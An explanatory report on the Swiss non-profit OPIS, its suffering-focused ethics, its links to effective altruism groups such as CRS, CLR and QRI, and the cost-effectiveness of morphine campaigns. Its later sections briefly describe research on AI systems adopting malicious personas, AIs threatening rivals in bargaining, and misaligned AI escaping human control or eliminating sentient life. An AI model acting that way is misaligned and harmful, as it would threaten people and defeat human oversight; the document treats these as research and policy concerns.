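# OPIS and the suffering-focused effective altruism community

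## What OPIS is and which groups it works alongside

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) is a small Swiss non-profit that wants societies to make preventing intense suffering, in humans and other animals, their highest ethical priority. Jonathan Leighton, who trained as a biochemist before turning to writing and campaigning about ethics, founded it in 2016 and still runs it. OPIS has its official seat in Geneva and relies on private donations. It describes itself as a "think-and-do tank", publishing arguments about ethics and policy and campaigning against specific causes of pain.

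Leighton places OPIS close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. A minority within that movement gives first priority to reducing suffering. Other organisations in or near this minority include the Center for Reducing Suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Qualia Research Institute.

### From morphine to governance

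Leighton studied at Harvard and received a doctorate in biochemistry from Basel in 1995, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*. He then spent several years in the Swiss fragrance industry and worked for a Geneva communications agency whose clients, according to OLBIOS's *Correspondent Switzerland*, included the Gates Foundation. His first book, *The Battle for Compassion*, came out in 2011, five years before he founded OPIS. In his second, *The Tango of Ethics* (2023), he rejects the idea that enough bliss can formally balance out extreme suffering.

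OPIS began with pain relief. In March 2018 it co-organised an expert panel at the UN Human Rights Council on access to morphine as a human right, a few months after a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* had documented how little morphine reaches patients in most of the world. The push came partly from effective altruists. Leighton credited another user's post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, with raising OPIS's interest in the problem. Palliative care associations then approached OPIS. Its work in Burkina Faso led to a national conference and, by OPIS's account, to the start of a process for setting up a palliative care programme with access to morphine. This policy step does not show how many patients have since received the drug.

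The other early campaign concerns cluster headache, a disorder with repeated attacks of excruciating pain around one eye, each lasting about 15 minutes to 3 hours. Many patients report that psilocybin and related psychedelics stop or prevent attacks, but they cannot legally get these drugs in most countries. OPIS published a policy paper on legal access in November 2020. It also reports that one of its partnerships led to Health Canada's first permission for a cluster headache patient to use psilocybin.

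OPIS now focuses mainly on what Leighton calls compassionate governance, which means getting governments and international bodies to put the prevention of intense suffering at the centre of their decisions. A long guide with that title appeared in June 2025, but the change of emphasis was gradual. *Help OPIS prevent intense suffering*, a public appeal from around 2020, already listed a global manifesto for ethical governance among the things Leighton wanted to write. By the time of *OPIS Autumn 2024 Fundraiser* (Leighton, 2024), OPIS had joined a coalition that campaigns for a global citizens' assembly, and Leighton described such work as essential to reducing extreme suffering over the long term.

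OPIS still works on pain relief alongside some newer projects. In 2024 it ran a survey of people who had suffered significantly from any physical or psychological cause. It hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 respondents, according to *Participants Sought for Wide-Ranging Survey on Global Suffering* (2024), an IAHPC notice to palliative care workers. OPIS also promotes measures of suffering for health economics, and concern for suffering within AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* (Leighton, July 2026) covers both old and new themes, from dying patients without morphine to autonomous weapons.

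### Effective altruism and suffering-focused ethics

Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s, largely around philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its adherents typically compare problems by their size, how much extra money or work would achieve, and how neglected they are. Their main causes have been global health, farmed animals and risks from new technology, especially AI. This method leaves open what counts as good, so two people can agree on every fact about a charity and still rank it differently because one cares mostly about adding happy years of life and the other mostly about preventing agony.

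The second person holds some form of suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that give first priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. Knutsson and Vinding's general introduction to the subject says that a view can be more or less suffering-focused. Some adherents judge acts only by their consequences, while others combine a duty to reduce suffering with individual rights or with virtues such as compassion. Others give suffering priority in politics and public policy, which is close to what OPIS asks of governments, but allow more room for other aims in private life.

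The choice between causes depends heavily on whether suffering gets extra weight or lexical priority. If *H* is the total happiness in an outcome and *S* is the total suffering, a classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by *H* − *S*. Someone who gives suffering extra weight ranks them by *H* − *wS*, where *w* is greater than 1. Even if *w* is a million, an outcome with one unit of suffering is good overall once it contains more than a million units of happiness.

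Lexical priority replaces the exchange rate with a ranking in which no amount of a lesser kind of harm can outweigh a greater kind. Many of its defenders hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the greater kind either. They first compare how much extreme suffering two outcomes contain and consider everything else only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No finite *w* reproduces this ranking, because a large enough amount of happiness would reverse it.

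Knutsson and Vinding use the label "weak negative" for views on which happiness counts but reducing suffering generally matters most. Their own position is stricter. They doubt that anything has positive value in itself, but think that even if some things do, preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating such value. They also describe a 1979 principle from the philosopher Ohlsson, which says it is unacceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives if doing so means someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering. Ohlsson's principle is as absolute as their position, but it forbids certain trade-offs rather than ranking whole outcomes.

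How bad suffering must be before it takes priority matters a lot. Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka's objection that negative utilitarianism, the view that one should only minimise suffering, implies that we should create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatic people in which one person has a brief toothache. The objection has force against anyone who gives all suffering absolute priority, but not against someone who reserves that priority for extreme suffering. A brief toothache falls well short of extreme suffering, which rates about 9 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and is so bad that the sufferer finds it unbearable.

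OPIS's language leans towards the lexical view. The organisation describes intense suffering as "on a whole different level" from minor suffering, and holds that nothing is more urgent. But it also supports efforts to reduce suffering of any kind, and its campaigns do not depend on the lexical view. Somebody who gives agony a heavy weight without giving it absolute priority could back its work on morphine and headaches, and probably most of the rest.

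### Three neighbouring groups

The writers Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a think tank. Vinding wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), and Baumann has written a book on how to avoid the worst futures. CRS starts from the view that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs (Center for Reducing Suffering, *About us*). It expects the long-term future to contain the vast majority of sentient beings, so its main priority is reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth so far. It mostly produces books and essays, and it also runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks. In a funding appeal, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its past budget at about $125,000 a year and expected a budget of at least $200,000 for 2026. Seven people worked there at the time, many of them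 part-time, and one co-founder said he needed no regular salary.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, also works on s-risks, but mainly through technical research on AI. It began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. Until the end of 2021 it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that has since closed. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the executive director left in January and one of his two successors left in August. In 2026 CLR has continued to study how language models come to adopt malicious personas. It has also continued to look for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before, so that a failed negotiation does less damage.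 CLR was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026.

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) is an American non-profit that Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Michael Edward Johnson founded in the late 2010s to study consciousness. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain. QRI's researchers are especially interested in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and they hope to describe it mathematically. QRI approaches suffering through a theory of experience, while CRS approaches it through ethics and CLR through the dangers of AI. QRI's work overlaps most with OPIS's on cluster headache, the subject of QRI's ClusterFree initiative.

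### Ties of work, money and acquaintance

OPIS's connection to effective altruism as a whole is easy to document, mostly from Leighton's own statements. He has called OPIS "EA-associated", and on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, he describes himself as closely connected to the community. The movement has no formal membership, but his activities support that description. Writing as jonleighton, he made six posts on the EA Forum between October 2018 and September 2024, ranging from a case for funding morphine access to "Promoting compassionate longtermism", which argued that effective altruists should give intense suffering more attention. He has also co-organised a workshop in the Swiss Alps for suffering-focused effective altruists from around Europe. When forum readers asked about donating, he invited them to discuss how OPIS would spend the money and offered to reserve donations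 for a particular cause.

OPIS's working partners come mostly from outside the suffering-focused effective altruism community. It names 19 organisations it has worked with, including the World Health Organization, Hospice Africa, the patient group Clusterbusters and the International Drug Policy Consortium. Most work in palliative care, headache advocacy, drug policy or citizen participation. The list does not include CRS, CLR or QRI, but OPIS does not present it as complete, so this is only weak evidence that OPIS has not worked with them. The list does suggest that a campaign for access to morphine or psilocybin mostly needs doctors, patients and officials.

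The clearest link between OPIS and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is an endorsement. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Leighton records that Vinding praised *The Tango of Ethics* for "charting a radical yet pragmatic path forward". This is good evidence of intellectual sympathy between the two writers, but it does not amount to a partnership between their organisations. CRS's *Team* page does not list Leighton among its staff or advisers.

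OPIS's list of collaborators and the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) accounts of its funding and grants show no direct tie between the two groups. There is an older, indirect link through Leighton, who sat on the advisory council of GBS Switzerland, a think tank for applying science and critical thinking to ethics, from 2014 to 2016, according to his Lifeboat Foundation profile. GBS Switzerland was a predecessor of the Effective Altruism Foundation and, according to CLR's *Transparency*, one of two bodies that carried out CLR's activities in 2015. Leighton very likely knew some of the people involved, but his advisory seat tells us little about whether he had any part in that work, and it ended in the year he founded OPIS.

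The four groups also have different sources of funding, as far as they disclose them. OPIS relies on private donors, whom it reaches partly through crowdfunding. CRS appeals for donations on the EA Forum but does not name its current donors. CLR has individual donors as well as institutional funders: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in effective altruism), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Macroscopic Ventures.

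Macroscopic Ventures is the funder most likely to connect these groups, because it is Swiss, rich and concerned with some of the same risks. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It held about $200 million at the time, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. As Macroscopic Ventures, it gave around $30 million in grants in 2025. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* names CLR among its past grantees and does not mention OPIS, CRS or QRI. The entry gives only examples, so Macroscopic may have made a smaller grant to one of those three.

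The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also gives grants. Its *CLR Fund* lists 46 made between September 2018 and March 2026, and none names OPIS, CRS or QRI as the recipient. Three recipients are anonymous, but they were almost certainly individuals, because their grants paid for university courses and time to reflect on a career. In its early years, the fund supported two organisations working on wild animal suffering. Since then it has mostly paid for research and study connected with s-risks or AI, so OPIS's campaigning for morphine is a poor fit.

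The only formal staff link is between CRS and CLR. Since 2021, Baumann of CRS has helped decide the CLR Fund's grants, which three people now choose by majority vote. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on reducing suffering and now advises CRS, was a manager of the fund until late 2021.

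## OPIS's argument that effective altruism undervalues extreme suffering

Leighton set out his disagreement with the movement most fully in "Promoting compassionate longtermism", posted on the EA Forum in December 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had just brought the idea to a wide public in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Leighton shares longtermists' concern for the distant future, but he thinks they worry too much about whether anyone will be alive then and too little about whether some of those people will be in agony.

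### The argument from urgency

Leighton holds that extreme suffering, at its worst, makes non-existence preferable, and that people in that state end their lives if they can. He mentions a patient he had supported who had SUNCT, a rare and very painful headache disorder, and had once attempted suicide. People who have never been through anything similar probably cannot imagine such suffering, so they may give it too low a priority.

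He then compares someone in agony, who urgently needs relief, with a happy being who does not yet exist and so lacks nothing. He argues that humanity could put off filling the universe with blissful beings for a long time, or forever, without harming anyone.

Leighton then makes the stronger claim that no amount of bliss elsewhere justifies extreme suffering. His example is the rape and murder of a child in front of the parents, which he thinks no number of blissful beings could make acceptable. MacAskill opens his book by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in turn. Leighton objects that many of those lives included torture, and that anyone reliving them would scream for the experiment to end.

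On its website, OPIS likewise denies that more happiness elsewhere can "cancel out" intense suffering. It calls its position "xNU+", where "NU" stands for negative utilitarianism, "x" limits the priority to extreme or intense suffering, and "+" leaves room for people to lead happy lives and keep some of their moral intuitions. OPIS is utilitarian only in wanting to have as much impact as possible. It rejects aggregation, or adding good and bad experiences into one total.

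Many people will accept the first two steps. The main exceptions are those who regard every unused star as a waste of possible happiness, a view that Leighton attributes to some effective altruists. The final step does not follow from the others, because urgency is about what to do first, while the claim about bliss is about which outcomes are better overall. Suppose a government can give a million existing people either mildly pleasant lives or wonderful ones, but the second policy will cause one of them an hour of agony. Since these people already exist, someone could agree with Leighton that creating happy people can always wait and still choose the second policy.

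To rule that out, Leighton needs the further premise that benefits to some people cannot make up for another person's agony. Philosophers often defend this premise on the grounds that the person who suffers is not the person who benefits. OPIS cannot easily use this defense, because it argues for compassion by claiming that the distinctness of our identities is an illusion. If we are all variations of one another, then trading one person's pain for other people's happiness looks more like enduring a painful operation for the sake of later health. Leighton's best reply is probably the scream in MacAskill's thought experiment, since a person under torture would refuse any such trade. But a person in bliss might accept it, and it is not obvious why the judgment made in the worst moments should decide the question.

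The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of effective altruism, argues against the strict view in his essay "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian" (2013). People willingly accept some suffering for great happiness, so a theory that forbids such trades can recommend lives that are worse for everyone. Restricting the ban to suffering above some threshold creates a different problem, because enough happiness could outweigh suffering just below the threshold, but no amount could outweigh suffering that is slightly worse.

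Leighton could answer that suffering changes in kind when it becomes unbearable, even if nobody can say exactly where that happens. He has also defended a weaker position that avoids the problem. In a 2018 case for funding access to morphine, he conceded that calling extreme pain infinitely more urgent than moderate pain might be unintuitive, but argued that even if the two differ only in degree, extreme pain could still be orders of magnitude worse. That weaker claim is enough to support nearly everything OPIS asks for in practice.

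Moral uncertainty supports a similar compromise. MacAskill and Ord, with Krister Bykvist, argued in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people who are unsure which ethical theory is right should take several into account. Someone who gives suffering-focused ethics a one-in-five chance of being correct should not let it override every other aim, including the survival of humanity, but should do more about agony than classical utilitarianism alone would recommend. If they simply divided their donations in proportion to their confidence in each theory, they would give a fifth to the causes that suffering-focused ethics ranks highest.

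### Survival and the quality of the future

Leighton also claims that the prominence of extinction risk and AI safety has pushed direct concern for suffering aside. He acknowledges that effective altruists prevent malaria, which spares people the disease as well as saving lives, and that some of them support group therapy for depression. They have worked against factory farming since early on, and some prominent members take the suffering of wild animals more seriously than many animal rights groups do. Leighton also accepts that preventing human extinction fits well with preventing suffering, since most catastrophes that could kill everyone would be horrible to live through.

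He thinks effective altruism lacks both direct relief of human pain and concern about future agony on a less than astronomical scale. He writes that longtermists readily agree that s-risks are important but find smaller risks easier to accept, even though each victim suffers just as much.

*What We Owe the Future* only partly fits this description. MacAskill spends much of the book on how values change and how bad ones might become permanent, and he devotes a chapter to whether the future will be good or bad. He is cautiously optimistic, largely because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things that way. This is a reason to expect more happiness than suffering, but it is less reassuring about agony, since much of the worst suffering today, such as that on factory farms, is a by-product of something else people want.

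MacAskill's more recent work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weakens Leighton's claim further. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, he separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does, and argues that the second deserves much more attention. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the value it could have. The expected value of the future is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill and Guive Assadi have since argued against the rule that altruists should simply try to avoid existential catastrophe.

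So "mostly about survival" is now a poor description of what MacAskill, longtermism's best-known advocate, writes, though donors and job-seekers may not have followed him. His concern for the future's quality is still broader than a concern for agony, because in his framework a future can fall short by missing out on vast amounts of possible happiness as well as by containing terrible suffering. Someone could accept everything in *Better Futures* and devote their career to turning a pleasant future into a magnificent one, which Leighton would regard as the least urgent task of all. MacAskill does consider views on which bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, so that even a small amount of suffering could spoil most of the future's value, but he does not base his argument on them.

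### Whether to entrench compassion now

The two men disagree most sharply about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change, perhaps because of AI. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues for postponing any lock-in to give humanity time to reflect, possibly for many centuries. People who had fixed their values a hundred years ago would have got many things badly wrong, and he sees no reason to think we are different.

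He also thinks that trying to lock in values is itself dangerous, particularly if it involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all domains. People who tried to fix their values through such a system might permanently lose control of it. And if rival groups expect a lock-in, each has a reason to achieve it first, by neglecting safety or even by using force. Ruling out lock-in would remove that incentive.

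Leighton doubts that we have centuries. He worries that a totalitarian government could use AI to entrench itself much sooner, and names Russia, China and, if events there went badly, the United States. Even a partial lock-in might be hard to escape. He also thinks we already know the most important values: extreme suffering is terrible no matter who experiences it, people have physical and emotional needs, and cooperation generally works better than confrontation. MacAskill considers it an unsettled question which beings have moral status. Leighton finds this puzzling, because to him any being that can suffer plainly deserves concern.

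MacAskill has moved closer to Leighton on timing. In "Persistent Path-Dependence", one of the *Better Futures* essays, he argues that AGI could, within the lifetimes of people now alive, make some values and institutions last for an extremely long time. If so, a plan to reflect for centuries could be cut off in the next few decades unless something protects it.

MacAskill's case against entrenching one's own values early is still the stronger one. Leighton's principles are easy to accept partly because they leave out the hard cases. Anyone designing a permanent system would have to decide which animals and computer programs can suffer, how far to intervene in nature, and whether to let one person suffer terribly to spare thousands of others something slightly less bad. Leighton himself warns against rushing to intervene in the wild, and concedes that there is no objectively correct procedure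 for such decisions. And if people who prioritise suffering may entrench their values, everyone else will claim the same right, which would restart the race that MacAskill fears.

Leighton's practical proposals resolve some of the disagreement. The post ends with plans for a report and a full-length film about compassionate governance, which could persuade people without preventing later generations from changing their minds. MacAskill also favours spreading general moral principles such as the Golden Rule, which Leighton endorses as long as it covers all sentient beings and puts the most urgent needs first. Leighton also asks how a society can avoid lock-in and still guarantee compassionate government. This is hard to answer because a society that keeps every option open also leaves cruelty possible. A permanent ban on torture, with most other matters left open to revision, might satisfy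 both men.

Leighton gives another reason for acting now. If an AGI eventually learns its values from human behaviour, the way we treat people and animals in agony today might have an enormous effect on it. This is the most speculative part of his case, and he does not claim that the scenario is the most likely one. Developers train current language models mostly on text and then deliberately adjust how they behave, so what people write and what developers choose probably matter far more to a model's values than how many patients receive morphine. The case for pain relief therefore has to rest on how it helps patients.

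### A test case: morphine in poorer countries

Untreated pain among the dying is a good test of whether effective altruists neglect extreme suffering. Sharma, Donaldson and Plant reviewed the problem in 2020 for the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), which compares charities by their effect on people's self-reported wellbeing. Rich countries met about 98% of the need for opioids among seriously ill patients, while low- and middle-income countries met about 5%. Three months of morphine could cost as little as $8. About 19 in 20 patients with moderate or severe cancer pain had mild pain or none when treated carefully. The main barriers were strict drug laws, a lack of medical training and unreliable supplies.

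In 2018, Leighton argued for funding campaigns to remove those barriers in small or medium-sized countries such as Burkina Faso and Guatemala. He imagined a $50,000 campaign with a 5% chance of changing government policy. If it succeeded, half of the 5,000 patients who needed morphine each year would get it for ten years, a total of 25,000 patients. Given the 5% chance of success, the campaign would help an expected 1,250 patients at a cost of $40 each.

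For comparison, Leighton estimated that a leading malaria programme prevented a case of malaria in a child for about $4. On his figures, morphine is the better buy only if relieving a dying patient's pain is worth more than ten times as much as preventing a case of malaria, even before counting the children whose lives the malaria programme saves. He could reasonably think that it is, but the $40 estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. If that chance were 1%, the cost would be $200. The estimate also excludes the drug, which he priced at about $36 for a month's treatment in lower-income countries.

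Forum readers raised the side effects of opioids and their misuse in West Africa. Leighton replied that side effects matter less to people who are dying of cancer, and that morphine under medical control is very different from drugs sold on the street. Another reader suggested treating trachoma, a painful eye disease, and cited a study that put the cost of surgery at 13 to 78 international dollars per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure that adds years lost to early death to years lived with disability. Trachoma surgery is a harder comparison for Leighton to answer, because it relieves pain without depending on a change in policy.

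Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and trains people to found them, assessed the problem in *Reducing Regulation to Enable Access to Pain Relief* (2020). It considered the area extremely important but scored the idea only 6.5 out of 10, and did not estimate its cost-effectiveness. It worried mainly that OPIS was already working on the issue, so donors might do better to support OPIS than a new charity competing with it for money.

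Three years later, Dupret, McGuire and colleagues (2023) estimated in HLI's *Pain relief* that campaigning for access to opioids was 93 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households. The estimate ranged from 18 to 168 times, depending on how they converted pain into wellbeing. One method implied that a one-point fall in pain on a 0 to 10 scale raises wellbeing by about 0.1 points, and another implied about one point. They also guessed that a campaign costing $500,000 a year would have a 10% chance of success each year.

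Two trainees at Charity Entrepreneurship questioned HLI's conversion rates and its generous allowance for benefits to patients' families, but still thought campaigns for opioid access were worth investigating further. A different group of trainees preferred to expand palliative care itself, partly because they feared that drugs would end up in illegal markets. *Improving access to palliative care*, which the second group wrote in late 2023, estimates that training staff to care for patients at home in sub-Saharan Africa would cost $5.35 per day of serious suffering averted.

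The most recent HLI estimate is much lower than the one from 2023. *Pain Cause Exploration 3* (Stewart, Dupret and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a plan by the charity Pallium India to expand palliative care into the state of Karnataka would produce 16 to 108 WELLBYs per $1,000. A WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The paper rates a back-pain programme that produced 15 to 21 WELLBYs per $1,000 at about twice the value of cash, so the Karnataka plan would be worth roughly 2 to 14 times as much as cash.

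The two HLI estimates concern different projects, but much of the gap comes from how long HLI assumed the relief would last. In 2023 it assumed each patient gained a full year of relief, worth 5.6 WELLBYs including benefits to the family. In 2026 it assumed two weeks, worth 0.07 WELLBYs after adjustments, one-eightieth as much. Two weeks may well be more realistic for somebody near death. The lower value also illustrates one of OPIS's complaints about such measures, that even terrible pain counts for little if it is short.

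Charity Entrepreneurship has become more enthusiastic. In *Improving Access to Pain Relief for People in Palliative Care in LMICs*, it modelled a charity that would help governments reform their laws, train clinicians and secure supplies. The cost ranged from $145 to $1,096 per DALY across ten countries, eight of which met its standard of $220 or less. The average was $151, presumably because a few large, low-cost countries account for most of the benefit. In February 2026, in *Introducing our newest recommended ideas*, it put pain relief on the list for that September's trainee founders. HLI wants a deeper study before it recommends any palliative care charity.

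Only modest sums reached Burkina Faso. Hospice Burkina, OPIS's local partner, asked the health ministry to help pay for a national conference and got nothing. An online appeal with OPIS then raised €10,000, according to *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso* (Lankoandé, Ouédroago et al., 2021). More than 100 people attended the conference in December 2019, but the pandemic delayed the follow-up, and the ministry had to be persuaded again each time its leadership changed. A later project trained 33 people in basic palliative care, as Ramsey reported in *It's a Start!*. That project was part of a scheme outside effective altruism, run by the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care, which now offers grants of $2,000 over two years. These are real achievements for the money, but they cannot confirm Leighton's figure of $40 per patient.

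Leighton is right that pain relief gets very little money. Stewart and colleagues, who thank him for comments on their report, put the combined yearly revenue of four leading palliative care groups in poorer countries at about $6 million. International aid for HIV/AIDS was about $16.5 billion in 2023. But governments and large health donors are mostly responsible for that gap. Effective altruists have at least looked at the problem. HLI and Charity Entrepreneurship, including its trainees, produced seven assessments between them from 2020 to 2026.

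The case does little to support Leighton's claim that work on extinction and AI crowded out concern for suffering. HLI and Charity Entrepreneurship compare pain relief with other ways of improving health and wellbeing. They hesitated mainly because they had little evidence about how much campaigns and training help patients. Leighton also mentions this difficulty in his post, and it probably explains their hesitation better than a focus on extinction and AI does.

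Leighton grants that the same money may prevent more suffering among animals than among people, because farms hold so many animals and campaigns can change conditions for large numbers at once. This is a particularly strong reply to OPIS, which cares about all sentient beings. An effective altruist who funds campaigns against battery cages instead of morphine may be following OPIS's principles more closely than OPIS did in Burkina Faso. Leighton objects that this leaves important human problems unattended, but on his own view the amount of agony prevented matters, regardless of who suffers it. He would do better to appeal to intensity, since many dying patients have said that their pain is unbearable and hens cannot tell us whether theirs is.

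## How OPIS differs from the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk

OPIS and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) both deny that happiness elsewhere can make up for extreme suffering, but they defend the claim differently. Leighton relies mostly on the urgency of agony, while Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, relies on the judgment of the person who suffers.

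We normally let people judge for themselves whether a pleasure is worth the pain. Vinding points out that this fails when one person finds their suffering too bad for any happiness to outweigh, while another feels a pleasure that seems to outweigh anything. He proposes siding with whoever is worst off. Suppose two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay on the ground, where they would be fine. One would love the ride and the other would find it very unpleasant. Vinding thinks common sense favours keeping both on the ground, and that many people would agree no matter how many eager children were waiting. If so, the case for sparing someone torture should be far stronger.

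The example is less decisive than Vinding suggests, because the eager children lose only a few minutes of fun. Families do take a miserable child on a long drive so that everyone else can have a holiday. He has better evidence in the testimony of people who have been through extreme suffering and say nothing could make up for it.

He calls suffering "black" if the sufferer judges that nothing could outweigh it, and "red" if it is intense but the sufferer does not judge it that way. In theory, he accepts that a split second of black suffering is worse than any length of red suffering. In practice, he would avoid both, since outsiders can rarely tell them apart and extreme pain almost always becomes unbearable if it lasts long enough. A later essay on lexical priority in practice appears in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

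Leighton also denies that many lesser pains can add up to agony. In his article *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he compares them to small hills, since climbing many of them never causes the altitude sickness that one Himalayan trek can. In *The Tango of Ethics* he commits to the idea that "existence does not justify extreme suffering", but he also makes room for people's desire to go on living and their revulsion at harming others, so he does not base every decision on the ranking alone.

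Leighton gives two reasons for this. In the book, he argues that people become frustrated and feel wronged when others override their intuitions, which can lead to conflict and much worse suffering. Vinding could fully accept this reason, since it treats respect for intuitions as a way to prevent agony. In the article, Leighton goes further and holds that any workable system must respect strong human intuitions "even if the consequence is a greater amount of extreme suffering", an exception that Vinding's principle does not allow.

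### One patient, two verdicts

Vinding describes Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns to two-thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him against his will for ten months, while he asked to die and tried several times to kill himself. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life happy, but according to Vinding he still wished he had died instead.

Vinding and Leighton would probably both have told the doctors to respect Cowart's refusal. Vinding's principle implies that no later happiness could justify what Cowart went through. Leighton would also object to the unbearable pain, and respect for people's autonomy is one of the intuitions he wants to protect.

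Now suppose the patient is unconscious, has no family and has never said what he would want. Treatment would bring weeks of unbearable pain followed by forty happy years, and without it he would die painlessly. On Vinding's principle, the doctors should let him die. Vinding also thinks it better that the person dearest to us die painlessly than live on and endure a period of extreme suffering, provided that nobody else suffers from the loss.

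Leighton could agree, because he denies that existence justifies extreme suffering. But he could also tell the doctors to save the patient, because the urge to preserve life is one of the intuitions he thinks we must respect. He doesn't say how strong an intuition must be to prevail, which makes his ethics easier to live by than Vinding's but harder to test.

The two men's views on animals are probably closer. Leighton thinks such intuitions constrain us less there, so we can aim more directly at preventing suffering, including by preventing the birth of animals that would suffer intensely.

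Both views face an objection from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper "The Weight of Suffering", described in an EA Forum *Summary*. If humanity survives, some future people will almost certainly live through torture. If no number of happy lives can outweigh theirs, extinction seems desirable. Leighton responds by supporting survival conditionally. He told effective altruists in *New book The Tango of Ethics* that it is only reasonable to try to preserve a future that reflects the importance of preventing extreme suffering. That leaves open what to do if such a future is out of reach. Vinding's principle gives no direct reason to want humanity to survive, but he recommends drawing on several moral foundations rather than relying on that principle alone.

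### S-risks and conflict between AI systems

The three organisations differ more in what they work on than in what they value. Baumann argued for CRS's focus on s-risks in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022).

Baumann describes several ways suffering could reach an astronomical scale. It could be a by-product, as it is on factory farms today, if a future economy ran on huge numbers of digital minds that could suffer. Someone could cause it on purpose, out of hatred or to carry out a threat. It could also happen without anyone causing it, for instance if wild animals live and suffer on many other planets. Since nobody can predict which of these is most likely, Baumann also looks for conditions that would make many of them worse, such as political polarisation and malevolent leaders.

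*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), written by two researchers at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), considers how AI far more capable than humans might create or prevent s-risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala said some of his colleagues thought such outcomes might be even more likely than extinction, though he added that this depended on many assumptions.

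Conflict between advanced AI systems is one of CLR's main concerns. Suppose one system cares about preventing suffering, and a rival threatens to create a million suffering minds unless the first hands over some resources. If the first refuses, the rival may carry out the threat to show that it is serious. In 2018 Baumann proposed giving an AI a harmless surrogate goal that it would care about just as much, such as preventing the manufacture of platinum spheres of a particular size. The rival could then threaten to make spheres instead, with just as good a chance of getting what it wants. If bargaining failed and the rival carried out its threat, it would make spheres rather than suffering minds.

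This is an early version of the "safe Pareto improvements" that CLR is still studying. It works only if the rival believes that the AI cares about the spheres, and if the AI doesn't give in to threats more readily than before. CLR's other current priority, malicious personas in language models, concerns the more direct danger that an AI might come to want to cause harm.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research is mostly what its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls targeted. A targeted approach changes a few specific things, such as how an AI handles threats, so it is less likely to have unintended effects elsewhere. The guide also describes broad approaches, such as promoting moral norms against risking large-scale suffering and making political institutions more stable. These could improve a wider range of futures and are close to what OPIS calls compassionate governance.

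### What OPIS has done on AI

OPIS set out its position on AI in one part of *Compassionate Governance*, its guide to preventing suffering through political and social reform. That part argues for trying to keep AI under control, and draws on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the technology ethicist Nell Watson and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems (OPIS, 2025). The guide also recommends citizens' assemblies, alternatives to first-past-the-post voting and specific policies to prevent suffering in humans, animals and possibly machines. The guide's launch panel brought together the head of PauseAI's American branch, a campaigner for plant-based food and a peace activist.

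Leighton had already argued for human control in *The Tango of Ethics*. He wrote that even a calculating mind needs a felt understanding of suffering to truly care about it, so compassionate, sentient beings should keep ultimate control. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he also supports a moratorium on creating any artificial system that might be conscious, because such a system might suffer severely.

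OPIS's most substantial work on the subject is *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026), in which Leighton and David Veldran argue that AI governance largely overlooks intense suffering. They discuss human misuse of AI and systems that escape control and pursue the wrong goals, but they particularly emphasize an uncontrolled AI that faithfully adopts society's present values. Such a system might expand factory farming or create copies of lives that contain severe, chronic suffering. CLR's bargaining research would do little to prevent this, because the system would be acting on the values it learned from us.

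Leighton and Veldran also count the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the harms that a misaligned AI could do. This clarification is useful because critics might expect someone with their ethics to welcome such an outcome. They want developers and policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep responsible human control and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values. Compassionate values matter because human control does not help farmed animals if the humans in charge are content with factory farming.

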